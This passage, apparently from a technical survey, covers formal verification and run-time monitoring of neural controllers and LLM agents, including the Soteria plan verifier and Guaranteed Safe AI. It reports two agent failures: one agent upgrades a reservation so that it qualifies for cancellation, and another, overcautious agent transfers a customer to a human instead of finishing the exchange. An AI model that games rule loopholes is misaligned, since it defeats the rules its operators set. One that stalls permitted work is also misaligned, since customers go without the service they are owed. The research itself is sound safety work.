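All these proofs concern a single call of the network, but a controller makes thousands of decisions in a row, and each one affects the situation in which it makes the next. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, use a simplified car to illustrate this problem. The car moves along a line and must keep its position *p* above zero, as if there were a wall at zero. The network chooses a velocity *v*, and at most *T* seconds pass before it chooses again.

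Suppose a verifier has proved that the network never drives the car towards the wall faster than 0.5 metres per second. If the car is 0.4 metres from the wall and *T* is one second, it can still hit the wall before the next decision. The proof is correct, but the property is too weak to keep the car safe.

Closed-loop verifiers deal with this by computing all the positions the car could be in after one decision, then after two, and so on. They have to overestimate these sets slightly, and each overestimate enlarges the next. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, explains that the accumulated error restricts such methods to a limited period. This is a problem for cars, which should be safe however long the trip is.

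Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, remove the time limit with a method called VerSAILLE. Differential dynamic logic describes systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion. Its formula [α]φ means that φ is true after every possible run of the program α. For the simple car, the method works as follows:

1. **Write a control envelope.** This is a rule that permits many actions without choosing one. Here it permits any *v* for which *p* + *Tv* > 0, so that the car cannot reach the wall before the next decision.
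2. **Prove the envelope safe.** The formula to prove, for any positive *T*, is *p* > 0 → [(choose a permitted *v*; move for at most *T* seconds)\*] *p* > 0, where the star means "repeat any number of times". Between two decisions, the car stays between *p* and *p* + *Tv*. Both are positive, so *p* > 0 is an invariant. A theorem prover called KeYmaera X checks the argument.
3. **Derive a condition on the network.** If *g*(*p*) is the velocity that the network chooses at position *p*, the condition is *p* + *T* · *g*(*p*) > 0 for every *p* > 0.
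4. **Check the network.** A network verifier searches for a *p* that violates this condition. If there is none, the car with this network never reaches the wall, however long it drives.

Let *T* be one second. A network that always chooses −*p*/2 passes, since *p* − *p*/2 is positive. If the network decides once a second, the car halves its distance to the wall each second and never reaches it. A network that always chooses −0.5 fails at *p* = 0.4, since 0.4 − 0.5 is negative.

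This method lets the theorem prover analyse the motion without the network, and leaves the network verifier only single decisions to check. The invariant connects the two, much as the safe set W does for a shield. Prebet and colleagues also use the condition from step 3 at run time, either in a monitor that switches to a fallback controller or in a shield. With an offline proof, the network can run without a monitor or shield, which is useful when there is no obvious fallback.

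Step 4 is harder for real vehicles because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, and ordinary network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore enclose each curve between straight pieces and pass the resulting linear problems to an existing verifier. Some of the violations it reports are false alarms caused by this approximation, so an SMT solver checks each reported region against the original condition. This is feasible because a ReLU network is a single linear function within such a region, which leaves the solver with only the few input variables to handle.

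Someone must also supply the envelope. Teuber and colleagues took theirs for aircraft from earlier research. *CESAR* (2023) presents a way to compute envelopes automatically. In its example, a train must stop before the end of its track. The computed envelope always permits braking but permits accelerating only when enough track remains.

### What the proofs found in aircraft and cars

Teuber and colleagues applied VerSAILLE to networks that tell a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each network has 270 ReLUs, and the previous advice determines which one is used. The analysis covered every input with a height difference of up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second, and 6 to 40 seconds until the aircraft meet, with the other aircraft in level flight.

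Of the eight networks, the two for "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe and the other six were unsafe. In one case, the previous advice was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and the network then advised descending at that rate. An avoidable near-collision followed six seconds later.

The method lists all the unsafe regions in the inputs it covers, between 5,259 and 49,428 for each unsafe network. These numbers don't indicate how often a pilot would get bad advice, because some regions may be tiny or rarely encountered. The two proofs of safety leave out the "clear of conflict" advice, and when Teuber and colleagues let the other aircraft climb or descend, they also found violations for the two networks proved safe.

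They also trained a network to steer an airship in changing wind. It performed very well on average in tests, but the verifier showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the input region, because it could fail in certain unlikely gusts.

In 2025 Prebet and colleagues extended the approach to a car on a single-lane motorway with another car ahead or behind. The envelope allows for reaction times and braking power that vary within known limits. They checked two networks trained in a driving simulator and found many unsafe decisions, partly because the simulator did not match the written description of the task. A network trained in such a simulator can learn behaviour that is harmless there but unsafe under the assumptions of the proof, and testing in the same simulator may not reveal it.

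The networks in these studies are small compared with those in the competition. Teuber and colleagues point out that verifiers for large image networks examine only a tiny part of the input space, whereas a controller needs a proof covering every state it may encounter. The most ReLUs they had verified in this way was 270, in the aircraft networks.

### After retraining

Retraining a network invalidates any proof about its weights, but with VerSAILLE the envelope and its proof remain valid, so engineers repeat only the check of the network. The check took between 17 minutes and five and a half hours for each aircraft network. If the new network fails, engineers can use the list of unsafe regions to decide which situations to include in the next round of training. Repeating the check is practical for a network that is updated once a month, but not for one that keeps learning while it steers.

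Some verifiers can also treat the weights as ranges, including the latest version of the tool NNV, according to Ladner and colleagues. One proof then covers every network whose weights lie within those ranges, which helps with small changes such as rounding. Retraining may easily move the weights outside the ranges.

Engineers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this can reduce their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, that classified 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly. For 66.0 per cent, a verifier could also prove that the answer stays correct if every pixel changes by up to 2/255. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, classified only 57.2 per cent correctly, and the share with a proof was 35.5 per cent.

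### When the inputs are pixels

The aircraft networks receive distances and speeds, so a designer can write "the other aircraft is directly ahead" as a few inequalities. A network that detects pedestrians receives pixels, and nobody can write "there is a pedestrian in this image" as a formula over them. If such a formula existed, engineers could use it in place of the network.

No formula defines what a pedestrian looks like, so most proofs about image networks start from a picture that a person has labelled. The condition to prove is that the network gives the same answer for every slightly altered version of that picture. The proof therefore covers only images very close to the labelled one. If each pixel may change by at most 1/255, for example, that is one step of brightness in an ordinary digital image. When a pedestrian takes a step to the left, many pixels change by far more than that,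 and the proof no longer applies.

Another approach places a second network, an image generator, in front of the one to be verified. One of the competition's problem sets does this for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. It produces the corresponding camera image, which the steering network takes as input. A verifier can treat the two networks as one with only four inputs, and a designer can again write conditions about position and heading. Nine of the 13 tools solved all 60 problems in this set.

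The proof covers every position and heading in the region, but only for images that the generator can produce. If the generator was trained only on images of a dry taxiway, the proof may not cover the same taxiway under snow.

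## Joining proofs made beforehand to checks at run time

Some designs combine an offline proof with a run-time check because neither is enough alone. A verifier can prove that a network steers an aircraft safely along a dry taxiway, but not that the taxiway will be dry tomorrow, so a system on the aircraft has to check that during the run. A run-time check can detect danger and switch to a fallback, but the fallback may also cause an accident, and engineers need to rule this out before the aircraft moves.

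### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, lets engineers use a controller that they cannot verify. That controller normally drives the machine, but when necessary a switch hands control to a simpler one that the engineers have proved safe. The simpler controller can be slow and clumsy because it only has to keep the machine safe.

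The switch must act while the simple controller can still recover. Suppose the warehouse vehicle has a top speed of 2 metres per second, brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and can switch controllers only every half second. From top speed, it needs 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop. If the switch leaves the learned controller in charge, the vehicle may travel another metre before the next chance to switch. At top speed, the simple controller therefore has to take over whenever a stationary obstacle is less than 2 + 1 = 3 metres away.

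The safety proof uses the invariant that any obstacle ahead is at least one braking distance away. Braking preserves it. The switch leaves the network in control only if nothing the network could do in the next half second would break the invariant. The proof holds for any network, as does the proof for a shield.

Simplex can be more restrictive than a shield, which permits an action if any strategy could keep the system safe afterwards. Simplex switches to its one fallback as soon as waiting longer might make that fallback fail. If the vehicle could steer around the obstacle but the fallback can only brake, Simplex will brake unnecessarily. In a busy aisle, the network may accelerate each time it regains control and the fallback may brake again at once, so the vehicle makes little progress.

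The calculation also assumes that the brakes work as well as they do in the model. On an oily floor, the vehicle may need 4 metres to stop, and switching at 3 metres would then be too late.

### Testing whether the world still fits the model

Mitsch and Platzer (2016) point out in *ModelPlex* that every model of a physical system deviates from reality. Their method uses the model to derive a run-time test of whether the machine still fits it. Their 2014 slides on *ModelPlex* describe it as "Simplex for Hybrid System Models", where a hybrid system is one that combines discrete decisions with continuous motion.

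Take a car on a straight line that can either accelerate at a fixed rate *A* or coast at constant speed. Let *p* and *v* be its position and speed at one decision, and *p*′ and *v*′ the values *t* seconds later. The model permits exactly two outcomes:

- The car accelerated, *v*′ = *v* + *At* and *p*′ = *p* + *vt* + *At*²/2.
- The car coasted, *v*′ = *v* and *p*′ = *p* + *vt*.

The model monitor checks whether the measurements fit either line. If the car coasts for one second from a speed of 2 metres per second, it should cover 2 metres. If a downhill slope makes the car cover 2.2 metres and end at 2.4 metres per second, neither line fits, and the monitor reports that the model is wrong. A separate controller monitor checks each choice before the car acts on it, and here it permits only accelerating at *A* or coasting.

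The theorem prover KeYmaera X derives such monitors and proves them correct. A monitor may raise false alarms if the derivation simplified the formula, but whenever it returns "true", the model permits the observed step. Real sensor readings never satisfy equations exactly, so a practical model must allow a range of values, and the safety proof must cover all of it.

The model monitor can check a step only after it has happened. On a gentle slope, the car still has time to respond to an alarm, but if a brake cable snaps just before a wall, the alarm comes too late. The monitor also relies on the measurements. If a learned detector misses a person, the measured motion of the vehicle still fits the model, so the monitor raises no alarm.

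### Learning within a verified model

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) use both monitors to restrict an agent that learns by trial and error. Their method, Justified Speculative Control, repeats these steps:

1. The model monitor compares the previous state, the last action and the current state.
2. If they fit the model, the agent chooses among the actions that the controller monitor permits.
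3. If they don't fit, the agent may choose any action.
4. The agent acts and learns from the result.

Fulton and Platzer proved that the agent stays safe during and after training as long as every step fits the model. The proof works for any learning algorithm, but it assumes that the agent can observe the whole state directly.

Step 3 does the opposite of Simplex, which would hand control to the fallback. Fulton and Platzer reason that the list of safe actions came from the model, which has just turned out to be wrong. On ice, for example, braking hard may be the most dangerous choice. But letting the agent try anything does not guarantee safety, so they also turn the monitor's yes-or-no output into a number that measures how badly the model fits, and reward the agent for returning to situations that the model describes. This reduced the number of unsafe states in experiments with a simple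 model of adaptive cruise control, though Fulton and Platzer call these results preliminary.

For a passively safe machine such as the warehouse vehicle, stopping still seems a better response to a broken model than experimenting. The case for experimenting is stronger for a drone, which has no action that is safe in all air conditions.

*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) proposed research on both weaknesses of the method. It suggested safety specifications for the vision systems that supply the state, and programs that adjust the model's assumptions while the machine runs.

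### Shielding only where the network may fail

Run-time checks take time at every step, and offline proofs can reduce that time. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 networks to steer past obstacles in a simple two-dimensional world and analysed the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a verifier found unsafe inputs for all of them. A shield prevented all collisions and changed at most 11 per cent of the actions, but it made the computation take 31 to 40 times as long.

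Corsi and colleagues therefore switch the shield off wherever they have proved the network safe. They prepare for this offline:

1. A sampling program divides the possible inputs into regions where the network seems safe and regions where it doesn't.
2. The network verifier Marabou checks the regions that seem safe. If it finds a violation, the region counts as unsafe.
3. Another program merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 per network, into fewer and larger ones that the system can look up quickly. Some safe inputs end up in these larger regions, which costs time but not safety.

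The table gives the range over five networks for each task. Slowdowns are relative to the network without a shield.

| Task | Slowdown with a full shield | Share of steps with the partial shield on | Slowdown with the partial shield | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional world | 31.1–40.0× | 28.6–44.5% | 13.1–21.5× | 40.7–64.8% |
| Robot navigation | 4.4–4.8× | 1.3–61.7% | 1.5–3.6× | 20.5–71.1% |

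Corsi and colleagues skipped the second step in the robot task to save time, so those results have only statistical assurance. That step took about two hours per network in the two-dimensional world.

Another drawback of these savings is that the guarantee, unlike that of an ordinary shield, holds only for the network that Marabou checked. A retrained network may make a new mistake in a region where the shield is off.

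### Soteria's verified plans

A language-model agent takes much longer to write a tool call than a monitor takes to check it, so switching the monitor off saves little time. The larger problem is that the agent may not recover after the monitor refuses a call. The small models in the *Verifier Tax* study rarely did. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the language model write a plan and proving properties of the plan before the agent calls any tool.

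Designers first need two kinds of specification. A tool contract states what must be true of a tool's inputs and what will then be true of its result. Other formulas express the company's written rules about sequences of calls. A language model drafts both from the company's documents, and people then correct the drafts against the written rules, clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of three collections of tasks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas.

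The plan is a guarded transition system, which consists of states and transitions between them. A transition can make one tool call. It may also have a guard, a condition on the data collected so far that must be true before the plan can take it. Plans may not loop back to earlier states. The program verifier Dafny, which passes its questions to the solver Z3, checks three things:

- **Tool contracts.** Every call meets the conditions on its inputs.
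- **Progress.** Every state is reachable, and the plan always has a next step until it reaches an end state.
- **Written rules.** Every possible run of the plan satisfies all the formulas.

If a check fails, Soteria sends the language model a diagnosis, and the model revises the plan. In the main experiments, the model could try again up to eight times.

### A cancellation plan that fails

He and colleagues illustrate this with a customer who wants to cancel a reservation. In a simplified version of the airline's rules, the agent may cancel only within 24 hours of booking, and it must first check that the customer hasn't already flown any part of the trip. The language model writes this plan:

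1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate how many hours ago the customer booked.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, cancel the reservation. Otherwise, end with "not permitted".

The plan passes the progress check, because the number of hours is always either at most 24 or more than 24. But it never checks for flown flights. The formula for that rule is:

for every call to *cancel*, there is an earlier call to *no-flown* for the same reservation, and that call returned "true".

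Dafny reasons about a record of the calls that each path through the plan would make, without running the tools. The record gives each call's step number, inputs and result. On the path that ends in a cancellation, it contains one call to *cancel* and none to *no-flown*. This makes the formula false, so Dafny reports an error and Soteria rejects the plan, leaving the reservation unchanged.

To repair the plan, the language model has to add both a call to *no-flown* and a guard that allows the cancellation only if the call returns "true". Without the guard, the plan could still cancel a trip that the customer has partly flown, because the tool may return "false". Dafny considers every result that the contracts allow, so the contracts serve as a model of the environment.

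Long plans fail more often, so Soteria provides verified sub-plans for common procedures such as cancelling and refunding. The main plan can call a sub-plan like a tool, and Dafny then relies on the sub-plan's contract instead of checking its steps again. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed all checks when sub-plans were available, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

### The monitor behind the plan

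The language model then carries out the task with the remaining steps of the plan in its prompt. The model can depart from the plan, so a monitor checks each call before it runs. If the model tries to cancel before calling *no-flown*, the monitor blocks the call and reports which check is missing.

After each call, the monitor compares the result with the tool's contract. If the cancellation tool returns a reservation that is still active, Soteria aborts the run, because the tool's contract is wrong and the proof about the plan no longer applies. Like a ModelPlex model monitor, this test compares the model with reality only after the call has been made.

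If no plan passes all the checks, Soteria uses the best one it has, adds warnings about the unproved rules, and relies on the monitor. Soteria also has a strict mode, which runs only fully verified plans and blocks every call that is not the plan's next step, even harmless ones. For example, if the customer asks about another reservation just before the cancellation, the agent can't look it up.

### Results on 207 tasks

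He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, a newer version of τ-bench, and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, which has long jobs involving files and documents. They compared it with four alternatives: no guardrail, AgentSpec, Agent Behavioral Contracts (which also checks formal conditions at run time), and NeMo Guardrails (in which a language model judges each call). The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without a violation. "Best other" is the highest score among the four alternatives.

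| Model | Airline, best other | Airline, Soteria | Retail, best other | Retail, Soteria | Toolathlon, best other | Toolathlon, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 | 60.0 | 20.2 | 35.1 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 | 62.0 | 38.6 | 45.6 | 2.3 | 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 31.6 | 56.1 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 | 88.0 | 46.5 | 90.4 | 11.6 | 18.6 |

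The improvement ranged from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. Conformance was 100 per cent in every case with Soteria and at most 93 per cent with the alternatives. As with Agent-C, the 100 per cent mainly confirms that the software works. Conformance can also be high because an agent achieves little. With GPT-5.4-mini on Toolathlon, AgentSpec reached 93 per cent conformance, but the agent completed no task without a violation.

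Soteria writes a new plan at each turn of a conversation, which makes it expensive for customer service. An airline task with GPT-5.4-mini cost 12.5 cents with Soteria and 3.1 cents without a guardrail. On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, Soteria reduced the cost with Opus 4.6 from 97 to 43 cents.

### What a plan adds to blocking

In principle, a verified plan can avoid dead ends that a monitor would permit. Agent-C, for instance, lets the shop's agent cancel an order before a manager has approved the required refund. Dafny would reject a plan that did this, because on one of its paths the manager refuses the refund after the order is cancelled. The language model would have to write a plan that gets approval before cancelling.

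A plan can also include required follow-up actions. For example, one Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A monitor can't enforce this by blocking calls, but Dafny can check before the run that every path through the plan includes the reading step. This check only helps while the agent follows the plan.

He and colleagues measured each component's effect on the airline tasks by adding the components one at a time. The row without a plan comes from their main experiment.

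| Version | GPT-5.4-mini, success | GPT-5.4-mini, conformance | Gemini 3 Flash, success | Gemini 3 Flash, conformance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 34% | 64% | 28% | 58% |
| Unverified plan | 44% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| With verification | 46% | 80% | 32% | 56% |
| With sub-plans | 50% | 80% | 38% | 58% |
| With the monitor | 60% | 100% | 62% | 100% |

Verifying the plan raised success by one task out of 50 for GPT-5.4-mini and by none for Gemini 3 Flash. The monitor made the largest difference for Gemini, and for GPT-5.4-mini it made as much difference as the first unverified plan. However, no version had the monitor without a plan or with an unverified one, so the experiment can't separate the plan's contribution from the monitor's. Agent-C, which uses no plan, would have been a useful comparison, but it was not included.

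Soteria's advantage over AgentSpec is also less certain in repeated runs. In five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria averaged 50.8 per cent success and AgentSpec 48.0 per cent, with overlapping confidence intervals. To save money, He and colleagues allowed only three retries per plan in these runs.

The best evidence for plans comes from Opus 4.6 on the retail tasks. Counting violations as well, it completed 53.5 per cent of the tasks without a guardrail, between 35.1 and 44.7 per cent with the three alternatives, and 90.4 per cent with Soteria. Without a guardrail, it often failed by being too cautious. In one task, it identified the customer, the order and the replacement product in 11 calls, then transferred the customer to a human instead of making the exchange. A monitor has nothing to block in such a run. A plan specifies the next call, although an unverified plan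 might have helped just as much.

Without a guardrail, Opus 4.6 completed 30.2 per cent of the Toolathlon tasks but broke a rule in most of them. With Soteria, it completed 18.6 per cent, all without a violation.

The guarantee covers only rules about tool calls. If the agent promises a customer a refund that the airline doesn't owe, it violates no formula. The formulas may also have loopholes. In one run without a guardrail, the agent upgraded a reservation to business class because business-class reservations qualify for cancellation. He and colleagues call this an unintended workaround. Yet their formula for eligibility is satisfied if any earlier lookup shows business class, so an agent could still upgrade the reservation, look it up again and cancel it. People had validated the formulas by hand, but He and colleagues still had to correct some and add others when they examined the results.

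### Who checks the checker?

Soteria's guarantee depends on the formulas and on the program that translates plans for Dafny, Dafny itself, the solver Z3 and the monitor all being correct. An error in the monitor is the most serious, because the monitor is the last check before a call runs.

One solution is a small, separately proved checker, as *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* requires. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that such a checker makes it safe to let language models write proofs, because it rejects any nonsensical proof and the model has to try again.

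VeriPhy, a system by Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, applies the same idea to controllers for physical machines. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes how it turns verified models into controller programs. A verified checker examines the proofs from KeYmaera X, so users don't have to trust the whole theorem prover. Another part of the proof covers interval arithmetic.

A verified program usually has to work with older, unverified software. *From Timed Automata to Go* addresses this for programs based on Uppaal-style models by adding run-time monitors to the offline proofs.

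A monitor is a good candidate for verification because its specification is already formal: it must block a call exactly when the call would make a formula false. Until recently, though, verifying even a modest program took a lot of expert work. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

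### Cheaper proofs about ordinary code

Language models are rapidly reducing this cost. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 849 proof tasks from real systems written in Rust. The models were given the specifications and had to write the proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 94 per cent of the tasks, at an average of $13.65 each. On the hardest project, when the researchers removed the intermediate results that human experts had supplied, it succeeded on 41 per cent, at $96 each.

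Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that by October 2026, Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many random inputs to see whether it crashes. A program converted these tests into specifications, and Claude had to prove that no input up to a certain size causes a crash. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, 900 times as many as for seL4, and adds that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs.

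The proofs cover 239 of these test programs, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Because they concern compiled code, they don't require trust in the compiler. But a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers, so a monitor with such a proof might permit every call.

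Proving that a program gives the right answers requires a specification of what is right. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue that specifications and models have become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. Their example is an Anthropic engineer who had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise part of the company's software. A couple of short prompts led to 16 bug fixes, but Tolmach and Klaus point out that the fixes don't show that the code is correct.

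When proofs take less work to produce, they can make the software around a learned component more reliable, including the switch, the fallback controller, the monitor and the tools, but they don't make the component's own behaviour easier to specify. Suppose Claude proves that the program running the warehouse vehicle's person detector never crashes, and even that it does every multiplication and addition correctly. The program then computes exactly the function that training produced. If that function returns "no person" for an image of someone crouching, so will the verified program.

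## What every proof assumes about rules, symbols and the world

A verified program can overlook a crouching person without making any error of logic. Its proof depends on three unproved assumptions: that the formulas express the rules people meant, that the symbols match the things they stand for, and that the environment model includes everything that can happen. Designers might hope to remove one of these assumptions by moving the logic into or out of the agent.

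### Rules: from sentences to formulas

Most safety rules start as ordinary sentences, and language models now do much of the translation into formulas. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes this step as the bottleneck of the whole field. Its main figures come from Planetarium, a benchmark in which a language model translates a description of a planning problem into PDDL, a formal planning language. A program checks whether the result is equivalent to a correct version.

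GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL in 96.1 per cent of cases but correct PDDL in only 24.8 per cent. About three quarters of its valid translations therefore described a different problem from the one in the text. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2 per cent.

GPT-4o came out in 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to current models. The evidence on newer models is indirect. Claude Sonnet 4.5's formulas for the monitor Agent-C worked as well as handwritten ones, but people had to correct the drafts for Soteria. Dantas and colleagues found no study with an error rate below 10 per cent for open-ended tasks. They rate the evidence for seven of their nine main claims as having the lowest certainty, because each claim rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

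A single mistranslation can make a valid proof misleading. Suppose the warehouse has the rule "after an alarm, the vehicle stays stopped until a supervisor clears it". If *alarm* is true only at the step when the alarm sounds, a correct translation is

G(*alarm* → (*stopped* W *cleared*)).

A language model writes this instead:

G(*alarm* → *stopped*).

The software stops the vehicle when the alarm sounds and lets it drive on at the next step. A model checker examines every reachable state, finds none in which the alarm sounds while the vehicle is moving, and reports that the software satisfies the formula. Then a worker falls and someone sounds the alarm. The vehicle stops for one step, then drives on while the worker is still on the floor. The checker's result was correct, but a manager who relied on it might have stopped posting someone to watch the aisle.

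*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests using AI to find cases in which two candidate specifications differ. For the two alarm formulas, a solver could produce a run in which the vehicle stops for the alarm and then moves without clearance. A supervisor who can't read temporal logic can still say that the rule forbids this. But if two language models make the same mistake, their formulas won't differ on it, and the solver will have no such run to produce. Other methods involve asking the user about ambiguous phrases or splitting a long requirement into simpler ones. According to Dantas and colleagues, these reduce errors but don't guarantee a correct translation.

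Putting the formula G(*alarm* → *stopped*) in the agent doesn't help, because the agent will itself conclude that it may drive on. If the agent reads the English sentence instead, no translation is needed, but then there is no formula to prove anything about.

### Symbols: what the checker reads

Suppose a shop's monitor enforces the rule "no refund unless the customer is verified". The monitor reads only a database field, which the login program sets when someone enters an email address and a postcode that match the records. The field shows that someone knew both, but a former partner of the customer might know them too. If the field stays set for an hour, the customer may also leave the computer while it is still set. In Rosenschein's sense, the monitor knows that it is dealing with the customer only if the customer is there in every possible world-state in which the field is set.

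The shop can make the login program send a code to the customer's phone. The field then means that someone has the phone, which is closer to what the shop wants but still not the same. However many checks the shop adds, the last link is always a physical process or a person's judgement, which people can test but can't derive from the formulas.

Some papers define the link between symbols and the world mathematically. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses labelling functions, which assign truth values to the symbols in each state and for each action. The paper's theorems are about these labels. If a symbol *highwater* gets its value from a float switch and the switch sticks, the label is wrong and the theorems apply to the wrong values. A trained network that supplies the labels may have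 learned the wrong meaning for a symbol, as happens in a reasoning shortcut.

It also matters who can change a symbol's value. A rule hardly constrains an agent that can make the rule's condition true by writing a sentence, so the monitor should read facts from a source the agent can't write to.

A designer could try to avoid the problem by writing the specification about the agent's beliefs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* considers this for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the world, so the designer might instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. A BDI agent's beliefs can be looked up directly, but nobody has a reliable way to extract beliefs from a large network. Even with one, the rule would allow harmful advice given in ignorance. For example, a chatbot that believes bleach is a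 medicine could recommend it.

### The world: what the model leaves out

Even ordinary software depends on things that its proofs leave out. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three systems whose developers had proved them correct. It found 16 bugs, none in the verified protocols, so the proofs had apparently worked where they applied. Eleven bugs were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the rest of the computer, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools.

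If designers write down their assumptions about the world, a program can watch for violations. The shield by Georgescu and colleagues watches for them and then repairs its own specification. The specification is written in GR(1), a part of temporal logic whose formulas have the form "if the environment behaves like this, the system will behave like that". Each side can contain starting conditions, rules about single steps, and conditions that must be true again and again. Computing a controller takes polynomial time for GR(1) but doubly exponential time for full temporal logic, so GR(1) makes it feasible to recompute a shield while the system runs.

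One of their examples is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding:

- **Guarantee 1:** if the water is high, the pump is on at the next step.
- **Guarantee 2:** if there is methane, the pump is off at the next step, because it could cause an explosion.
- **Assumption 1:** after the pump has run for two steps in a row, the water is no longer high.
- **Assumption 2:** high water and methane never occur together.

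If they do occur together, the guarantees require the pump to be both on and off, and an ordinary shield has no defined response. The adaptive shield goes through these steps:

1. A checker detects that the current state violates assumption 2 and pauses the agent.
2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they permit what has happened. Here it can simply drop assumption 2.
3. A synthesis tool tests whether the system can still keep both guarantees. It can't, and the tool returns a way for the environment to force a violation.
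4. The learning program uses this to weaken a guarantee. The first one becomes "if the water is high and there is no methane, the pump is on at the next step".
5. The synthesis tool computes a new shield.

Step 4 involves a judgement that doesn't follow from the logic. Weakening guarantee 2 would also remove the contradiction, but the pump would then run in methane. Georgescu and colleagues weaken guarantee 1 because they assume that running the pump in methane is the greater danger.

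The agents trained in a simulated mine where assumption 2 was true and were then tested where it could be false. They followed the rules in every test episode with the adaptive shield, and in none with any of three fixed shields. But these were the repaired rules, which let the water stay high for as long as there is methane.

The second experiment used the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The specification assumed that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step, but the researchers doubled this rate once 48 units were left. In every test episode, the adaptive shield kept the submarine from running out of oxygen, but it could no longer guarantee that the submarine would reach divers at some depths.

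The rate of oxygen use doubled at a favourable time. The submarine rises 4 units of depth per step, so it needs 23 steps to surface from the greatest depth, 92. At the doubled rate, 48 units of oxygen last 24 steps. If the rate had doubled when the submarine was at the bottom with 40 units left, which is safe under the original assumption, the oxygen would have lasted only 20 steps. The checker would have detected the violation, but no repair could have saved the submarine.

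The checker cannot detect other violations at all. To guarantee that high water always eventually recedes, the designer has to assume that methane will repeatedly clear for two steps in a row. No finite trace can refute this, so after a long wait the checker can only issue a warning. The checker also relies on the labels being correct. If the methane sensor fails and always reports clean air, assumption 2 will seem to be true. If carbon monoxide fills the mine, the checker will report nothing, because no formula mentions it.

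### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 co-authors want to extend such guarantees to very capable AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the AI itself can remain a black box, because a verifier has to approve what it does. The verifier needs a safety specification and a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's outputs. The paper ranks ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

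| Component | A weak version | A stronger version | One of the most ambitious versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained black-box simulator | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | Rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Handwritten formulas for a few limited properties | Everything that people might want, in every context |
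| Verifier | Ad hoc tests | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The world model has attracted the most criticism. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, notes that engineers formally verified properties of the landing software for the Perseverance rover, which reached Mars in 2021, but proved nothing about the landing itself. In one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

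Dickson considers living things much harder still. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body for years, starting from detailed measurements of it. In 2022 the most advanced simulations could cover about 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and the human body has about 36 trillion cells.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be vague as long as it is true. Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50, which may be enough for a safety proof and doesn't require exact starting conditions. For a virus, she proposes modelling each viral protein together with each protein on the surface of human cells to see whether the virus could get in. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, but she thinks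 a virus that passed it could not infect anyone.

This makes the model much smaller, partly by narrowing the question. A virus that destroys wheat would pass the test, since it can cause a famine without entering a human cell. The test also assumes that biologists know every way a virus can enter a cell.

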